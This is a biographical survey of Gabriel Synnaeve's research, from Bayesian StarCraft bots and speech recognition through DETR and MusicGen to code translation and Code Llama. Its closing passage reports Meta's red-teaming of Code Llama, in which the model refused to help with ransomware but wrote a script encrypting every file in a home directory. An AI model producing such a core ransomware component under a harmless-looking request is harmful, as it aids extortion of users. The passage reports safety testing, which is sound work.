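# Gabriel Synnaeve's career: from Bayesian StarCraft programs to code models at Meta

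## StarCraft programs and infant speech, 2009 to 2015

Gabriel Synnaeve is a French machine-learning researcher who has worked on programs that play the video game StarCraft, speech recognition, computer vision, and AI models that write code. In 2015 he joined FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, then called Facebook AI Research and now called Fundamental AI Research. The online bibliography ML Anthology lists 46 of his publications from 2015 to 2026. He is first author of three, and most of the others have four or more authors.

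Synnaeve's doctoral programs were probability models, whose parts a person can read and change one at a time. He worked with neural networks, reinforcement learning (RL) and large language models (LLMs) later. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple numerical units, and training on examples sets the strength of the connections between them. RL trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its own actions. An LLM is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, which lets it write text or code.

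In 2009, according to a biography published by Facebook AI, Synnaeve worked at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, where he applied inductive logic programming, a technique that derives logical rules from examples, to systems biology. He then completed a doctorate at the University of Grenoble in 2012 under Pierre Bessière of the Collège de France in Paris, who had helped develop a probabilistic method for programming robots. Synnaeve wrote on his student web page that he wanted to apply this method to multiplayer games because they lie between the real world and a simulator. A game's world is finite and has no faulty sensors, but the other players are human.

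Ronan Le Hy had already applied the method to first-person shooters. In *Teaching Bayesian Behaviours to Video Game Characters*, Le Hy, Arrigoni, Bessière and colleagues (2004) built characters that choose among elementary behaviours from moment to moment and can learn by imitating a player. They used a technique that Le Hy (2007), in *Playing to train your video game avatar*, calls inverse programming. The programmer states, for example, how likely low health is given that the character is fleeing, instead of writing the rule "if health is low, flee". Synnaeve first modelled a World of Warcraft player. In *Bayesian Modeling of a Human MMORPG Player*, Synnaeve and Bessière (2010) had the program choose an action and a target among allies and foes, and showed how recorded human sessions could supply the probabilities.

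### Bayesian programming

Bayesian programming means building a program as a probability model. The programmer chooses the variables that matter and writes their joint distribution, the probability of every combination of their values, as a product of smaller factors. This step rests on assumptions about which variables depend on which. Each factor then gets a form, such as a table or a bell curve, and data fill in the free numbers. After that, anyone can put a question to the model by fixing the variables they know and asking for the distribution of the ones they want. Synnaeve and Bessière (2011), in *A Bayesian Model for Plan Recognition in RTS Games applied to StarCraft*, give the general formula:

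$$P(\text{Searched}\mid\text{Known})=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{\text{Free}}P(\text{Searched},\,\text{Free},\,\text{Known})$$

"Free" covers all variables that are neither asked about nor observed. The sum runs over every value these variables could take, so the answer accounts for them even though they are unobserved. Dividing by Z, the probability of the known facts, makes the results add up to one. In a large model the sum takes too long to compute, so the two researchers kept theirs small enough to compute it exactly during a game.

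The numbers in this example are invented. An opponent can open with a rush, which is an early attack with cheap troops, or with an economic opening, which delays fighting in order to grow. Based on past games, the probability of a rush is 0.4 and that of an economic opening is 0.6. A scout then sees a second barracks at three minutes. Suppose 80% of rushing players have one by then, and 20% of the others. Multiplying gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for the rush and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for the economic opening. Their sum, 0.44, is Z. Dividing each product by Z gives updated probabilities of about 0.73 for the rush and 0.27 for the economic opening.

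Suppose an attack comes within two minutes in 90% of rushes and 10% of economic openings. The program can estimate the chance of such an attack without settling on one opening. The opening is now the free variable, so the program sums over both possibilities, which gives 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.68. Before the scouting, the same sum gave 0.42.

### Strategy, tactics and units

StarCraft is a real-time strategy (RTS) game in which players gather resources, build and fight at the same time, without taking turns. Each player sees only part of the map, and the rest is hidden by the "fog of war". Commercial RTS programs of the time often cheated, by gathering resources faster or by seeing through the fog, and still became predictable. In *Bayesian Models for Video Games*, a summary of his thesis, Synnaeve (2012) wrote that he wanted to make stronger opponents that adapt to the player,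 give developers tools for balancing a game, and test robotics methods on a new kind of problem.

He split the game into strategy (economy, technology and types of army), tactics (where armies go) and the control of individual units. Competition programs commonly divided the game this way. His approach was distinctive, according to *Multi-scale Bayesian modeling for RTS games*, because its models pass probability distributions to one another, so a model at one level can account for the uncertainty in another's output.

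At the strategic level, Synnaeve and Bessière built a full-size version of the example above in *A Bayesian Model for Opening Prediction in RTS Games with Application to StarCraft* (2011). They took replays, the game logs that players save and study, labelled each with its opening by a partly automatic method, and learned the model's probabilities from them. *Inferring Strategies from Limited Reconnaissance in Real-time Strategy Games* (2012), by outside researchers, describes the model as a joint distribution over strategy categories, game states and observations, whereas much earlier work had either sorted openings into a few categories or followed the state of the game.

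The plan-recognition paper did without the labels. Its model infers the opponent's build tree, the set of buildings put up so far, which determines what troops can follow. It has four kinds of variable: the build tree *B*, the time *T*, a yes-or-no observation *O* for each building that a scout may have seen, and a switch *λ* that enforces consistency. Their joint distribution is

$$P(T,B,O_{1:N},\lambda)=P(T\mid B)\,P(B)\,P(\lambda\mid B,O_{1:N})\,P(O_{1:N})$$

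The switch rules out any build tree that lacks a building already seen. For example, a tree of pylon, gateway and core remains possible after the program sees a core, but not after it sees a forge. The remaining trees start out equally likely, and the program then compares them by game time, using a bell curve for when skilled players reach each tree. A tree with few examples gets a wide curve, so one odd game does not mislead the program. The rules of StarCraft allow roughly 500 to 1,600 combinations of distinct buildings, depending on the player's faction, but many never occur in serious play. Synnaeve and Bessière kept only trees that occurred in their replays, counting some repeated buildings as well. That left 810 trees for Terran, 346 for Protoss and 261 for Zerg.

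They tested the model on 8,806 replays of highly skilled players, training it on nine tenths and predicting the rest. With every building visible, the most probable tree differed from the real one by 0.54 buildings on average. With 80% of the observations removed at random, the difference rose only to 1.13. The model was less accurate at predicting future buildings, especially with few observations. Allowing for one wrong or missing building, its single best guess reached 1.2 buildings ahead, and a probability-weighted average over all guesses reached almost four. With 80% of observations missing, those figures fell to 0.16 and 0.89. Random removal is probably also easier to handle than real scouting, which tends to miss whole corners of a base at once. Learning from about 1,000 games took a tenth of a second on a 2.8 GHz desktop processor, and each answer took a hundredth of a second.

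The tactical model's inputs include the opponent's likely technology and uncertain estimates of where enemy units are. An opponent who probably has no building for aircraft will probably not attack by air. In *Special Tactics*, Synnaeve and Bessière (2012) use the same model to predict the opponent's attacks and to choose their program's own. They learned its parameters from game states re-created from replays and tested how well it predicted attacks under realistic conditions.

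They released the data too, along with the code that extracts it, in *A Dataset for StarCraft AI & an Example of Armies Clustering* (2012), which also groups armies by their composition. On his student page, Synnaeve wrote that "Science has to be spread, read, evaluated, replicated, or it is not science," and refused to review for any venue that was not open-access.

The difficulty at the lowest level is the number of possible moves. A unit can take a new action every 1/24 of a second, and even with only ten actions each, 20 units have 10²⁰ joint moves. In *A Bayesian Model for RTS Units Control applied to StarCraft*, Synnaeve and Bessière (2011) therefore modeled each unit as an independent robot. Each unit chooses between 24 directions and standing still. For each option, it combines probabilities for the objective, the expected damage, friendly and enemy units in the way, and obstacles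 such as cliffs. This is Le Hy's inverse programming again, since the tables give the probability of each perception given the direction the unit takes.

Each unit treats the order from the tactical level as one more perception, giving it a lot of weight when rushing to a target and very little when fleeing. The researchers set most of the tables by hand and left it to future work to learn them through reinforcement learning.

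The experiment compared four controllers in battles between equal armies of 12 or 36 Dragoons, a ranged ground unit, with at least 200 battles per pairing. Two controllers used the Bayesian model, one always moving in the most probable direction and the other choosing a direction at random in proportion to its probability. The other two were StarCraft's own AI and a simple program that chose targets by the same rule as the Bayesian controllers, so that good targeting alone could not explain a win.

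With 12 units a side, both Bayesian controllers beat StarCraft's AI in 93% of battles, and the random draw beat the fixed choice in 76%. With 36 units, the fixed choice won only 3% of battles against the random draw, because units that all pick the best direction head for the same spot and collide, while the random draw spreads them over the good options. The simple program did no better than StarCraft's AI overall (it won 59% of the small battles, and StarCraft's AI won 64% of the large ones), so the movement model accounts for the Bayesian controllers' advantage. A further trial against the winner of the 2010 AIIDE competition, a yearly contest between StarCraft programs, ended in a tie, with wins for ranged units and losses for units that fight at close quarters.

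### The bot in competition

The researchers combined these models in a complete player, BroodwarBotQ. They had evaluated each model separately, so only full games could show how the parts worked together. The bot placed fourth of ten at AIIDE in 2012, according to both Facebook AI's biography and the final standings, winning 979 of 1,656 games, or 59.1%. Skynet, by the independent programmer Andrew Smith, finished first with 84.4%, followed by Aiur with 72.2% and UAlbertaBot with 68.6%. BroodwarBotQ lost most of its games against each of these three, and also against AdjutantBot, which finished fifth. It owed its rank to heavy wins over the lower half of the table, such as 182 out of 184 games against the last-placed bot.

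Fourth place was BroodwarBotQ's best result. At AIIDE in 2011 it had come ninth of 13 with 32.8%, and at another 2012 contest, held at the IEEE's games conference, it came seventh with 47.9%. The bot crashed in 67 of its 360 games at AIIDE in 2011 (19%) and in 88 of 1,656 the year after (5%). More stable code must account for part of the rise, but it is unclear from the standings how much was due to that rather than to better models or different opponents.

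In 2013 Synnaeve was second author, after Santiago Ontañón, of a survey of RTS game AI and of the StarCraft competitions. His co-authors included several of his rivals: Alberto Uriarte (who wrote the bot Nova), Florian Richoux (Aiur) and David Churchill (UAlbertaBot).

### Learning sounds from pairs of words

Synnaeve had also mentioned on his student page an interest in how people learn so fast, with so much prior knowledge to build on. After his doctorate, he studied this as a postdoctoral fellow with Emmanuel Dupoux at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, where Dupoux's team was trying to reverse-engineer how babies acquire language.

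An ordinary speech recogniser learns from recordings with written transcripts. Babies learn phonemes, the sounds such as /t/ and /p/ that distinguish one word from another, without transcripts or anyone labelling the sounds for them. But by six to nine months they know the meanings of some common nouns, and they can tell speakers apart before their sense of phonemes resembles an adult's. Synnaeve and Dupoux (2014) asked in *Weakly Supervised Multi-Embeddings Learning of Acoustic Models* whether a network could learn phonemes from such clues alone. The question also matters in practice because many languages lack large collections of transcribed speech.

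Their tool was a Siamese network, two copies of one neural network with the same weights. Each copy receives a short slice of sound, 11 time steps of 40 frequency measurements, and turns it into two lists of 100 numbers called embeddings. One embedding is for the word and the other for the speaker. Training needs to know only whether the two slices come from the same word and whether they come from the same speaker. For the speaker embeddings *y* of slices A and B, with S = 1 for the same speaker and S = 0 for different ones, the loss that training tries to reduce is

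$$L_S = S\,(1-\cos(y_A,y_B)) + (1-S)\,\cos^2(y_A,y_B)$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore moves the embeddings of matching pairs toward the same direction and those of other pairs toward right angles. The word loss has the same form, and the total loss is the sum of the two.

Sound categories emerge because the researchers stretched paired recordings of a word in time, so that a /t/ in one lined up with the /t/ in the other. Over many words and voices, the network must give similar embeddings to slices that play the same part, though no one has labelled the phonemes. An earlier 2014 paper by Synnaeve, Thomas Schatz and Dupoux had shown that this works with words alone. In the new work, the researchers tested whether one network could also learn about voices without getting worse at words.

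The data consisted of 76,407 pairs of matching words, drawn from 1,057 different words spoken by 12 people in the Buckeye corpus of recorded speech. The researchers scored the result with a test called ABX. A and B are two short sequences, spoken by one person, that differ in the middle phoneme, such as /a-t-i/ and /a-p-i/. X is one of those sequences spoken by someone else, and the embedding passes if it places X nearer to the matching sequence. Guessing would score 50%. Another version swaps the roles of speaker and phoneme to test whether the network recognises a voice across different phonemes.

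The network trained on both tasks did best across the two tests, slightly ahead of the single-task networks, mostly because it recognised speakers better. Training on speakers alone made phonemes harder to tell apart than they were in the raw sound measurements, while training on words alone made speakers easier to tell apart. Synnaeve and Dupoux interpret this to mean that speakers differ in small departures from the usual pronunciation, so a system must detect the phoneme to recognise the speaker. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network on full phoneme labels. It scored 81.9% on phonemes across speakers, which they treat as an upper bound, but only 54.8% on speakers across phonemes.

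They also measured whether the activity of each unit in the network varied more between phonemes or between speakers. The speaker embedding contained almost only speaker information. Many units in the phoneme embedding still responded to both, which suggests that the network had not fully separated phoneme information from speaker information.

The experiment has an obvious gap as a model of infancy because its same-or-different labels were correct ones taken from the annotated corpus, while a baby would have to discover them. The paper acknowledges this and calls itself a feasibility study. It appeared at the 2015 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), but it is unclear in which track. ML Anthology lists it without the mark it gives to workshop papers, which alone does not establish that it was in the main track, and a short feasibility study would be more typical of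 the workshop track.

Synnaeve, Dupoux and others soon worked on the missing step. Their 2015 study, cited alongside the ICLR paper in *Learning weakly supervised multimodal phoneme embeddings* (2017), combined time-stretching with a deep network to model speech without supervision. *Joint Learning of Speaker and Phonetic Similarities with Siamese Networks* (2016) expanded the approach from an experiment with 12 speakers to one with 360 hours of recorded speech. It also introduced a more efficient way of choosing pairs and a version of the network that compares three sounds at a time. By then Synnaeve was at FAIR, where he had also returned to StarCraft, this time with neural networks.

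## Games, speech and vision at Facebook AI Research, 2015 to 2022

Synnaeve joined FAIR as a postdoctoral researcher in 2015 and later became a research scientist there, according to Facebook AI. He had previously designed probability models by hand. At FAIR, he and his colleagues trained neural networks to find the combinations that mattered in fairly raw data. This approach takes far more data and computing power, and the resulting models are much harder to inspect.

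### Learning to fight in StarCraft

The first obstacle was that StarCraft had no convenient connection to machine-learning software. *TorchCraft* (Synnaeve, Nardelli and colleagues, 2016) describes software that connects the game to Torch, a learning library that Ronan Collobert had helped write. TorchCraft injects a small server into the running game. The server sends the state of the game to the learning program, receives orders and passes them to the units. Besides the screen image, the program gets a structured list with each unit's position, hit points, weapon range and the time until it can fire again, so researchers can try many kinds of model without first training them to interpret images. Florian Richoux, whose bot Aiur had finished ahead of Synnaeve's in 2012, was a co-author. DeepMind's paper on a research environment for the game's sequel, *StarCraft II* (2017), cites TorchCraft.

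Synnaeve's 2011 paper on unit control had left reinforcement learning to future work. *Episodic Exploration for Deep Deterministic Policies* (2016), which he wrote with Nicolas Usunier, Zeming Lin and Soumith Chintala, applied it to unit control. Usunier and Synnaeve share first authorship of the paper, which the team presented at ICLR in 2017. They left out the economy and the fog of war and studied single battles against StarCraft's built-in AI. Every nine frames, or about 0.4 seconds, each unit gets one order: move in one of eight directions, stay put, or attack a particular enemy. The units choose one after another in random order, and each choice takes account of the orders already given, which avoids a search through every combination of orders.

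A neural network scores each order from 17 facts about every unit on the field, such as its type, remaining hit points and distance from the proposed target. The reward is the damage dealt minus the damage taken, scaled to the number of units still alive so that the opening exchanges do not dominate.

Most RL algorithms explore by taking a random action now and then. In a battle, random orders mainly scatter the army, which loses before the program has learned anything useful. The researchers instead altered the controller once, at the start of a battle, and kept the alteration until the end. Their network turns a situation *s* and an order *a* into a list of numbers, Ψ(*s*, *a*), and a final layer with weights *w* converts the list into a score. During one battle the program picks the order

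$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a}\,\langle w+\delta u,\;\Psi(s,a)\rangle$$

Here *u* is a random direction drawn before the battle and δ sets the size of the change. The update moves *w* toward *u* if the battle goes well and away from *u* if it goes badly. A related update adjusts the rest of the network. The paper gives only a partial mathematical justification for this related update and calls the algorithm a heuristic.

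The table shows win rates over 1,000 test battles. Marines are ground troops with guns, Wraiths are aircraft, and Zealots fight at close quarters. The simple rules include attacking the nearest enemy and leaving the units to the built-in AI. Q-learning and policy gradient are standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Battle | Best simple rule | Q-learning | Policy gradient | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
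| 5 Marines against 5 | 96% | 99% | 92% | 100% |
| 15 Marines against 16 | 81% | 13% | 19% | 79% |
| 15 Wraiths against 17 | 20% | 16% | 14% | 49% |
| 3 Zealots and 2 Dragoons a side | 83% | 61% | 69% | 90% |

The new method clearly beat the other two learning algorithms in the larger battles, but its advantage over simple rules was less consistent. Its controllers also varied in how well they handled armies of other sizes. The one trained on 15 Marines against 16 won only 17% of battles with 18 against 20, while the built-in AI won 63% of those battles. The Wraith controller won 76% at 18 against 20, compared with 71% for the best rule. According to the paper, a human expert wins every battle in the training scenarios, partly by pulling damaged units out of the fight, which none of the networks the researchers tried learned to do well.

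### Predicting what the fog hides

*Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games* (Synnaeve, Lin and colleagues, 2018) reintroduced the fog of war. Synnaeve and Lin contributed equally, and the other authors include Usunier, Nicolas Carion and Jonas Gehring, who later worked with Synnaeve on code models. Their "defogger" estimates which enemy units are where, now or up to 30 seconds ahead. Synnaeve's doctoral model of enemy plans had inferred only which buildings an opponent owned.

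The researchers used 65,000 games between skilled humans, including 59,060 for training and 3,297 for the final test. A replay contains the whole state of the game, so they could show a neural network what one player had seen and compare its answer with the actual state. They divided the map into squares and counted the units of each type in each square, from the third minute to the eleventh. A convolutional network, which slides small filters across a grid, compressed each moment of the game. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, combined that moment with earlier ones, and a decoder turned the result back into unit counts for every square.

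The researchers compared their models with the rules that competition bots rely on. One rule keeps each enemy unit where the bot last saw it, another never removes a unit from its record, and a third adds the buildings an opponent must own to have produced the units seen so far. They scored both the models and the rules with F1, which balances missed units against false alarms and is 1 for a perfect answer. For predictions 15 seconds ahead on the finer grid, the better of two network designs scored 0.48 on hidden units, against 0.26 for the best rule. On the presence of enemy buildings, it scored 0.94 against 0.88. The gain was smaller for buildings because bots can already deduce many of them from the rules of StarCraft.

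To test whether better forecasts would win more games, the researchers also connected the defogger to a rule-based Zerg bot. Its opponents included Synnaeve's old rivals Skynet and UAlbertaBot. Over 1,820 games per setting, the bot won 61% with normal vision. It won 66% when a forecast of the game five seconds ahead guided what it built, the same share as when the researchers gave its building module the true state of the game. The forecast result was the best of nine combinations of which forecast the bot received and how it used it, so the real gain may be somewhat smaller.

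When the bot used the forecasts to move armies, the five-second one made no difference and the 30-second one cut the win rate to 50%. Fluctuating estimates could make the army advance and then retreat, losing units each time. But true information also lowered the win rate, to 57%, when the bot used it only for tactics, so at least part of the problem was the bot's rules, which its programmers had tuned for normal vision. As a next step, the paper proposes models that predict how a game would unfold given a player's own strategy, so that a program could plan by testing choices in the model.

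Usunier and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the best StarCraft bots played at the level of strong amateurs, and that a learned controller for the full game was out of reach. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar, trained by playing many versions of itself against one another, played full games of StarCraft II at Grandmaster level, the top league of ranked human play. This did not show how well a learned bot could play the older game that Synnaeve used, but StarCraft could no longer serve as the standard example of a game too hard for machine learning. Cost became a larger concern, and *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which cites the AlphaStar paper, aims to make research on full strategy games affordable.

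ML Anthology lists no paper by Synnaeve with StarCraft in its title after the defogger paper. He continued to study how many agents coordinate, and in 2019 he published a paper with Carion, Usunier and Alessandro Lazaric on methods that still work in scenarios absent from training.

### From sound to letters

Speech recognisers of the mid-2010s usually needed several rounds of training. An initial model matched each moment of a recording to a speech sound, and the final network learned from that alignment. In *Wav2Letter* (2016), Collobert, Puhrsch and Synnaeve trained a single convolutional network to turn sound into letters. Every 20 milliseconds, it scored each of 30 symbols: the letters of the alphabet, the apostrophe, silence and two signs for repeated letters.

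A transcript contains the word "cat" but no record of when each letter begins. Over five time steps the word can stretch in six ways, such as c-c-a-a-t or c-a-a-a-t. The training criterion, which the researchers named ASG, considers all of them at once. If *s*(π) is the total score of one way π of filling the time steps, including learned scores for passing from one letter to the next, training reduces

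$$L=-\log\sum_{\pi\in\text{correct}}e^{s(\pi)}+\log\sum_{\pi\in\text{all}}e^{s(\pi)}$$

The first sum covers every way of stretching the correct transcript, and the second covers every possible sequence of letters. The loss falls as the correct transcript takes a larger share of the total. The usual criterion, CTC, also sums over alignments but allows a blank symbol between letters. ASG has no blank and writes a double letter with a repetition sign, as in "caterpil2ar". The two gave nearly equal letter error rates on clean speech, 10.1% and 10.5%, but ASG took less than half as long to compute on long recordings when both ran on CPUs.

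A separate decoder searches for the words that best fit both the letter scores and a language model, which here is a table of how often short sequences of words occur. The system reached a word error rate of 7.2% on the clean test recordings of LibriSpeech, a public collection of about 1,000 hours of English audiobooks. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. This version used a hand-designed summary of the sound as input, while one that used the raw waveform had a word error rate of 10.1%. Baidu's Deep Speech 2 did slightly better than Wav2Letter, but it had trained on 12,000 hours of speech.

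*Letter-Based Speech Recognition with Gated ConvNets* (Liptchinsky, Synnaeve and Collobert, 2017) added gates that control which information passes through the network. The network matched the best letter-based systems on recordings of people reading newspaper text, though systems based on speech sounds still had the best results. *wav2letter++* (2018) provided a faster open-source toolkit for building such systems. By January 2020 the group, with Vineel Pratap as first author, had built a recogniser for live speech that handled almost three times as much audio as a conventional system and made fewer errors.

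### Learning from speech without transcripts

All these systems depended on transcripts. In *End-to-end ASR* (2019, revised 2020), Synnaeve, Xu and colleagues studied how much a recogniser could gain from recordings without transcripts. Synnaeve is the first of nine authors, six of whom contributed equally.

The researchers trained a first model on the 960 transcribed hours of LibriSpeech and used it with a language model to transcribe 53,800 hours of other audiobooks. They then trained a new model on both sets, treating the machine's transcripts, called pseudo-labels, as if they were correct. The language model's text included books read in the recordings, which could have revealed the correct words, so the researchers first removed those books, 13% of the text.

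The best models were transformers, networks in which each part of the input can draw directly on every other part. Without a language model at test time, pseudo-labels cut the word error rate on LibriSpeech's harder test recordings from 6.98% to 4.88%. On the development recordings, more than half of the improvement came from the first 1,000 hours of pseudo-labeled audio, and the rest came from the next 52,800. A model trained only on pseudo-labels had a word error rate of 5.43% on the harder development recordings, compared with 7.31% for one trained only on human transcripts. This was partly because there was more pseudo-labeled audio and it was more varied. The language model had also corrected the pseudo-labels, and the new network learned some of the language model's information from them, since adding a language model at test time then helped much less.

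*Self-training and Pre-training are Complementary for Speech Recognition* (Xu, Baevski and colleagues, 2020) combines pseudo-labels with wav2vec 2.0, a network that first learns from untranscribed recordings by identifying hidden parts of them. Synnaeve is the seventh of eight authors. The table gives word error rates on LibriSpeech's two test sets, all obtained with a language model.

| Study | Transcribed speech | Untranscribed speech | Clean | Harder |
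|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synnaeve and colleagues | 960 hours | none | 2.33% | 5.17% |
| Synnaeve and colleagues | 960 hours | 53,800 hours | 2.09% | 4.11% |
| Xu and colleagues | 960 hours | 53,200 hours | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | 10 minutes | 53,200 hours | 3.0% | 5.2% |

With ten minutes of transcribed speech, the combined method roughly matched what the earlier study had achieved with 960 hours of it and no other recordings. However, much of that accuracy came from a language model trained on a large collection of books. Without the language model or pseudo-labels, the pre-trained network had a 40.2% error rate even on clean speech when given ten minutes of transcripts.

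LibriSpeech covers only English, and *MLS* (2020), by Pratap, Xu and colleagues, extended the approach to eight languages, with about 44,500 hours of English and 6,000 hours of the other seven combined. Synnaeve is fourth of five authors. A recogniser made a rough transcript of each 10-to-20-second clip, and a search found the matching passage in the book. The researchers dropped clips whose rough transcript differed from the passage by more than 40%, and had people correct clear errors in the test sets. Coverage is very uneven, with 1,967 hours of training speech in German and 104 hours, from 11 speakers, in Polish. *LegoSLM* (2025), a study that connects speech recognisers to LLMs, still used the collection.

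### Finding objects as a set

Training a single network from input to output had worked for speech and translation, but object detectors still depended on hand-designed steps. A typical detector started from many candidate boxes, adjusted and labelled them, and deleted near-duplicates by a fixed rule. In *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020), Carion, Francisco Massa and colleagues removed both the candidate boxes and the deletion step. Carion and Massa contributed equally, Synnaeve is third of six authors, and Usunier is fourth.

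Their system, DETR, passes the image through a convolutional network and then a transformer, which relates distant parts of the picture. A second part of the transformer fills 100 slots at the same time. Each slot produces either a box with a label, such as "dog", or "no object". Most slots produce "no object" because the images in COCO, the test collection, contain seven labelled objects on average.

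The slots have no fixed order, so training must first decide which prediction to compare with which real object. DETR pads the list of real objects *y* with "no object" until it has N entries, as many as there are predictions ŷ, and looks for the one-to-one pairing σ with the lowest total cost:

$$\hat{\sigma}=\arg\min_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}(y_i,\hat{y}_{\sigma(i)})$$

A slot matches an object well when it gives the right label a high probability and its box lies close to the real one. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best overall pairing efficiently. Training then improves the label and box in each matched pair. If two slots draw a box around the same dog, only one can be paired with it. The other is trained to output "no object", so the network learns to avoid duplicates. As a check, the researchers also applied the usual deletion rule.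 It improved detection after the first layer of the second part, where the network cannot yet compare the slots' results, but made it slightly worse after the last layer.

They mainly compared DETR with Faster R-CNN, a detector that others had refined for years. They strengthened Faster R-CNN with longer training and some of DETR's techniques, which raised its average precision from 40.2 to 42.0. This score runs to 100 and measures how well a detector finds objects, labels them correctly and places boxes tightly around them. DETR also scored 42.0 with a simpler design, about the same number of parameters and similar speed. It scored higher on large objects (61.1 to 53.4) but lower on small ones (20.5 to 26.6), and it needed 500 passes through the training images, against about 109 for the strengthened Faster R-CNN. Later researchers worked on these shortcomings, and *Object Detection with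 Transformers* (2023) reviews the detectors that followed.

### EnCodec and MusicGen

Synnaeve's audio work moved from recognising sound to producing it. Alexandre Défossez, the first author, worked with Jade Copet, Synnaeve and Yossi Adi on *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (2022), which introduced EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio. According to *EnCodecMAE* (2023), an encoder turns each second of sound into 75 lists of numbers. For each list, the system picks the closest of 1,024 entries in a first codebook, then uses a second codebook to match the remaining difference, and so on. A decoder rebuilds the sound from the chosen entries. Each choice takes ten bits, so two codebooks need 1,500 bits per second, the lowest rate the researchers report. The entries can also serve as tokens, the units that a language model predicts. Copet, Kreuk and colleagues used them this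 way in MusicGen, which produces music from a written description or a melody. They presented it in *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (2023), on which Synnaeve is sixth of eight authors and Défossez last. According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), MusicGen replaced the three successive models of Google's MusicLM with one transformer. It handles four streams of tokens at 50 steps per second and starts each stream one step after the previous one. Thirty seconds of music therefore take 1,503 steps, instead of the 6,000 needed to predict every token one at a time.

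## Code translation, Code Llama and learning from execution, 2021 to early 2025

From 2021 Synnaeve worked increasingly on models that write code. His speech recognisers had learned from unchecked pseudo-labels, but a computer can check code by running it and comparing the result with the right answer.

### Translations that pass tests

Companies that want to move old software to a newer programming language have few examples of the same program in both languages, so a translation model has little to learn from. TransCoder, which Baptiste Rozière, Guillaume Lample and two colleagues built in 2020, learned to translate between Java, Python and C++ without such pairs. It used back-translation, in which the model translates a function into another language and then practises recovering the original from its own translation. If the translation is wrong, the model trains on a faulty pair. Small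 errors usually do more harm in code than in ordinary language because they can break a program. For example, dividing two whole numbers with "/" drops the remainder in Java but keeps the fraction in Python. TransCoder copied the "/" unchanged, which broke a function that prints a number in binary.

In *Leveraging Automated Unit Tests for Unsupervised Code Translation*, Rozière, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed faulty translations by running them. Synnaeve is fifth of the six authors and Lample is last. The researchers took about 333,500 Java functions and used the open-source tool EvoSuite to write unit tests, which run a function on chosen inputs and check the results. Weak tests would let errors through, so they kept only sets of tests that caught more than 90% of the small faults planted in the code, which left about 103,500 functions. Simple scripts rewrote the tests in Python and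 C++. The model then generated 20 translations of each function, and the researchers kept the first one that passed every test. Training on these pairs of original and translated functions improved the model, which could then produce more pairs.

The best version correctly translated an average of 66.3% of test functions across the six directions between the three languages, compared with 53.7% for the best earlier models and 51.7% for TransCoder alone. The largest gain was in translating from Python to C++, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 56.7%.

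In a version that rebuilt its whole training set each round, accuracy reached 63.1% after three rounds but fell to 59.4% after the fourth. Rozière and colleagues attributed the drop to a mismatch between their generated tests and what programmers expect. For example, a Java function that computes factorials with long integers returns a negative number for 21, because the correct answer is too large to store. Python returns the correct answer, which most programmers would want, but that answer fails tests derived from the Java function.

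### Code Llama

A request in plain English specifies the new code less exactly than a function to be translated does, so a model that works from such requests also needs a good grasp of ordinary text. In August 2023, Meta released Code Llama, a family of models made by training its existing general LLM, Llama 2, further on code. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) describes the work. Meta AI credits Rozière with starting the project. Synnaeve is the paper's last author and one of five core contributors, along with Rozière, Jonas Gehring, Fabian Gloeckle and Sten Sootla. The models have open weights, so others can download and run them, and their licence allows commercial use.

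Llama 2 had been trained on two trillion tokens, of which only 80 billion were code. To make Code Llama, the researchers trained it on 500 billion more, 85% of them code. To check whether starting from Llama 2 helped, they also trained from scratch an identical network with 7 billion parameters on the same code. By the end of its training, this network predicted code only as well as Code Llama had about halfway through.

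An ordinary LLM continues a text from its end, but programmers often insert code in the middle of a file. The researchers cut training files at two random points and moved the middle part to the end, with markers between the parts. The model still predicts one token after another, but it has the code on both sides of the gap before filling it. Training this way lowered average scores on ordinary code writing by about one percentage point or less. At first, only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models could fill gaps.

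Longer inputs required a change to how the model represents position. Llama 2 rotates pairs of numbers inside the network by an angle that depends on a token's place in the text. For the token at position *n*, pair *i* turns by

$$n\,\theta^{-2i/d}$$

where *d* is the length of the list of numbers. The researchers raised θ from 10,000 to 1,000,000, which slows the rotations and weakens the model's bias toward nearby tokens. They then trained on sequences of 16,384 tokens, four times Llama 2's limit. The models remained stable on inputs of up to 100,000 tokens, although they became less reliable at finding a particular value in inputs longer than those they had trained on.

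For the version that follows instructions, the researchers again used tests as a filter. Llama 2 wrote 62,000 programming questions, about 52,000 of them distinct, and the smallest Code Llama wrote tests and ten solutions for each. The researchers kept the first solution that passed, which gave them about 14,000 examples. Passing these tests is weaker evidence of correctness than passing EvoSuite's, because the same model wrote the tests and the solutions, and the same error can appear in both.

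The table gives pass@1, the share of problems solved at the first attempt, on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The 70-billion-parameter Code Llama models followed in January 2024.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 30.5% | 45.4% |
| StarCoder Python, 15.5 billion | 33.6% | 52.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.1% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4 | 67.0% | not reported |
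| Code Llama, 7 billion | 33.5% | 41.4% |
| Code Llama, 34 billion | 48.8% | 55.0% |
| Code Llama – Python, 34 billion | 53.7% | 56.2% |
| Code Llama – Instruct, 70 billion | 67.8% | 62.2% |

At its release, then, Code Llama was ahead of the open model StarCoder and about level with GPT-3.5, but well behind GPT-4.

### Requests for malicious code

Meta ran three exercises in which 25 employees, including specialists in malware and offensive security, tried to make the instruction-following models produce harmful output. They paid particular attention to requests that could have a harmless or a harmful purpose. The model refused to help write ransomware, but it wrote a script to encrypt every file in a user's home directory. Such a script has legitimate uses but is also a central part of ransomware.

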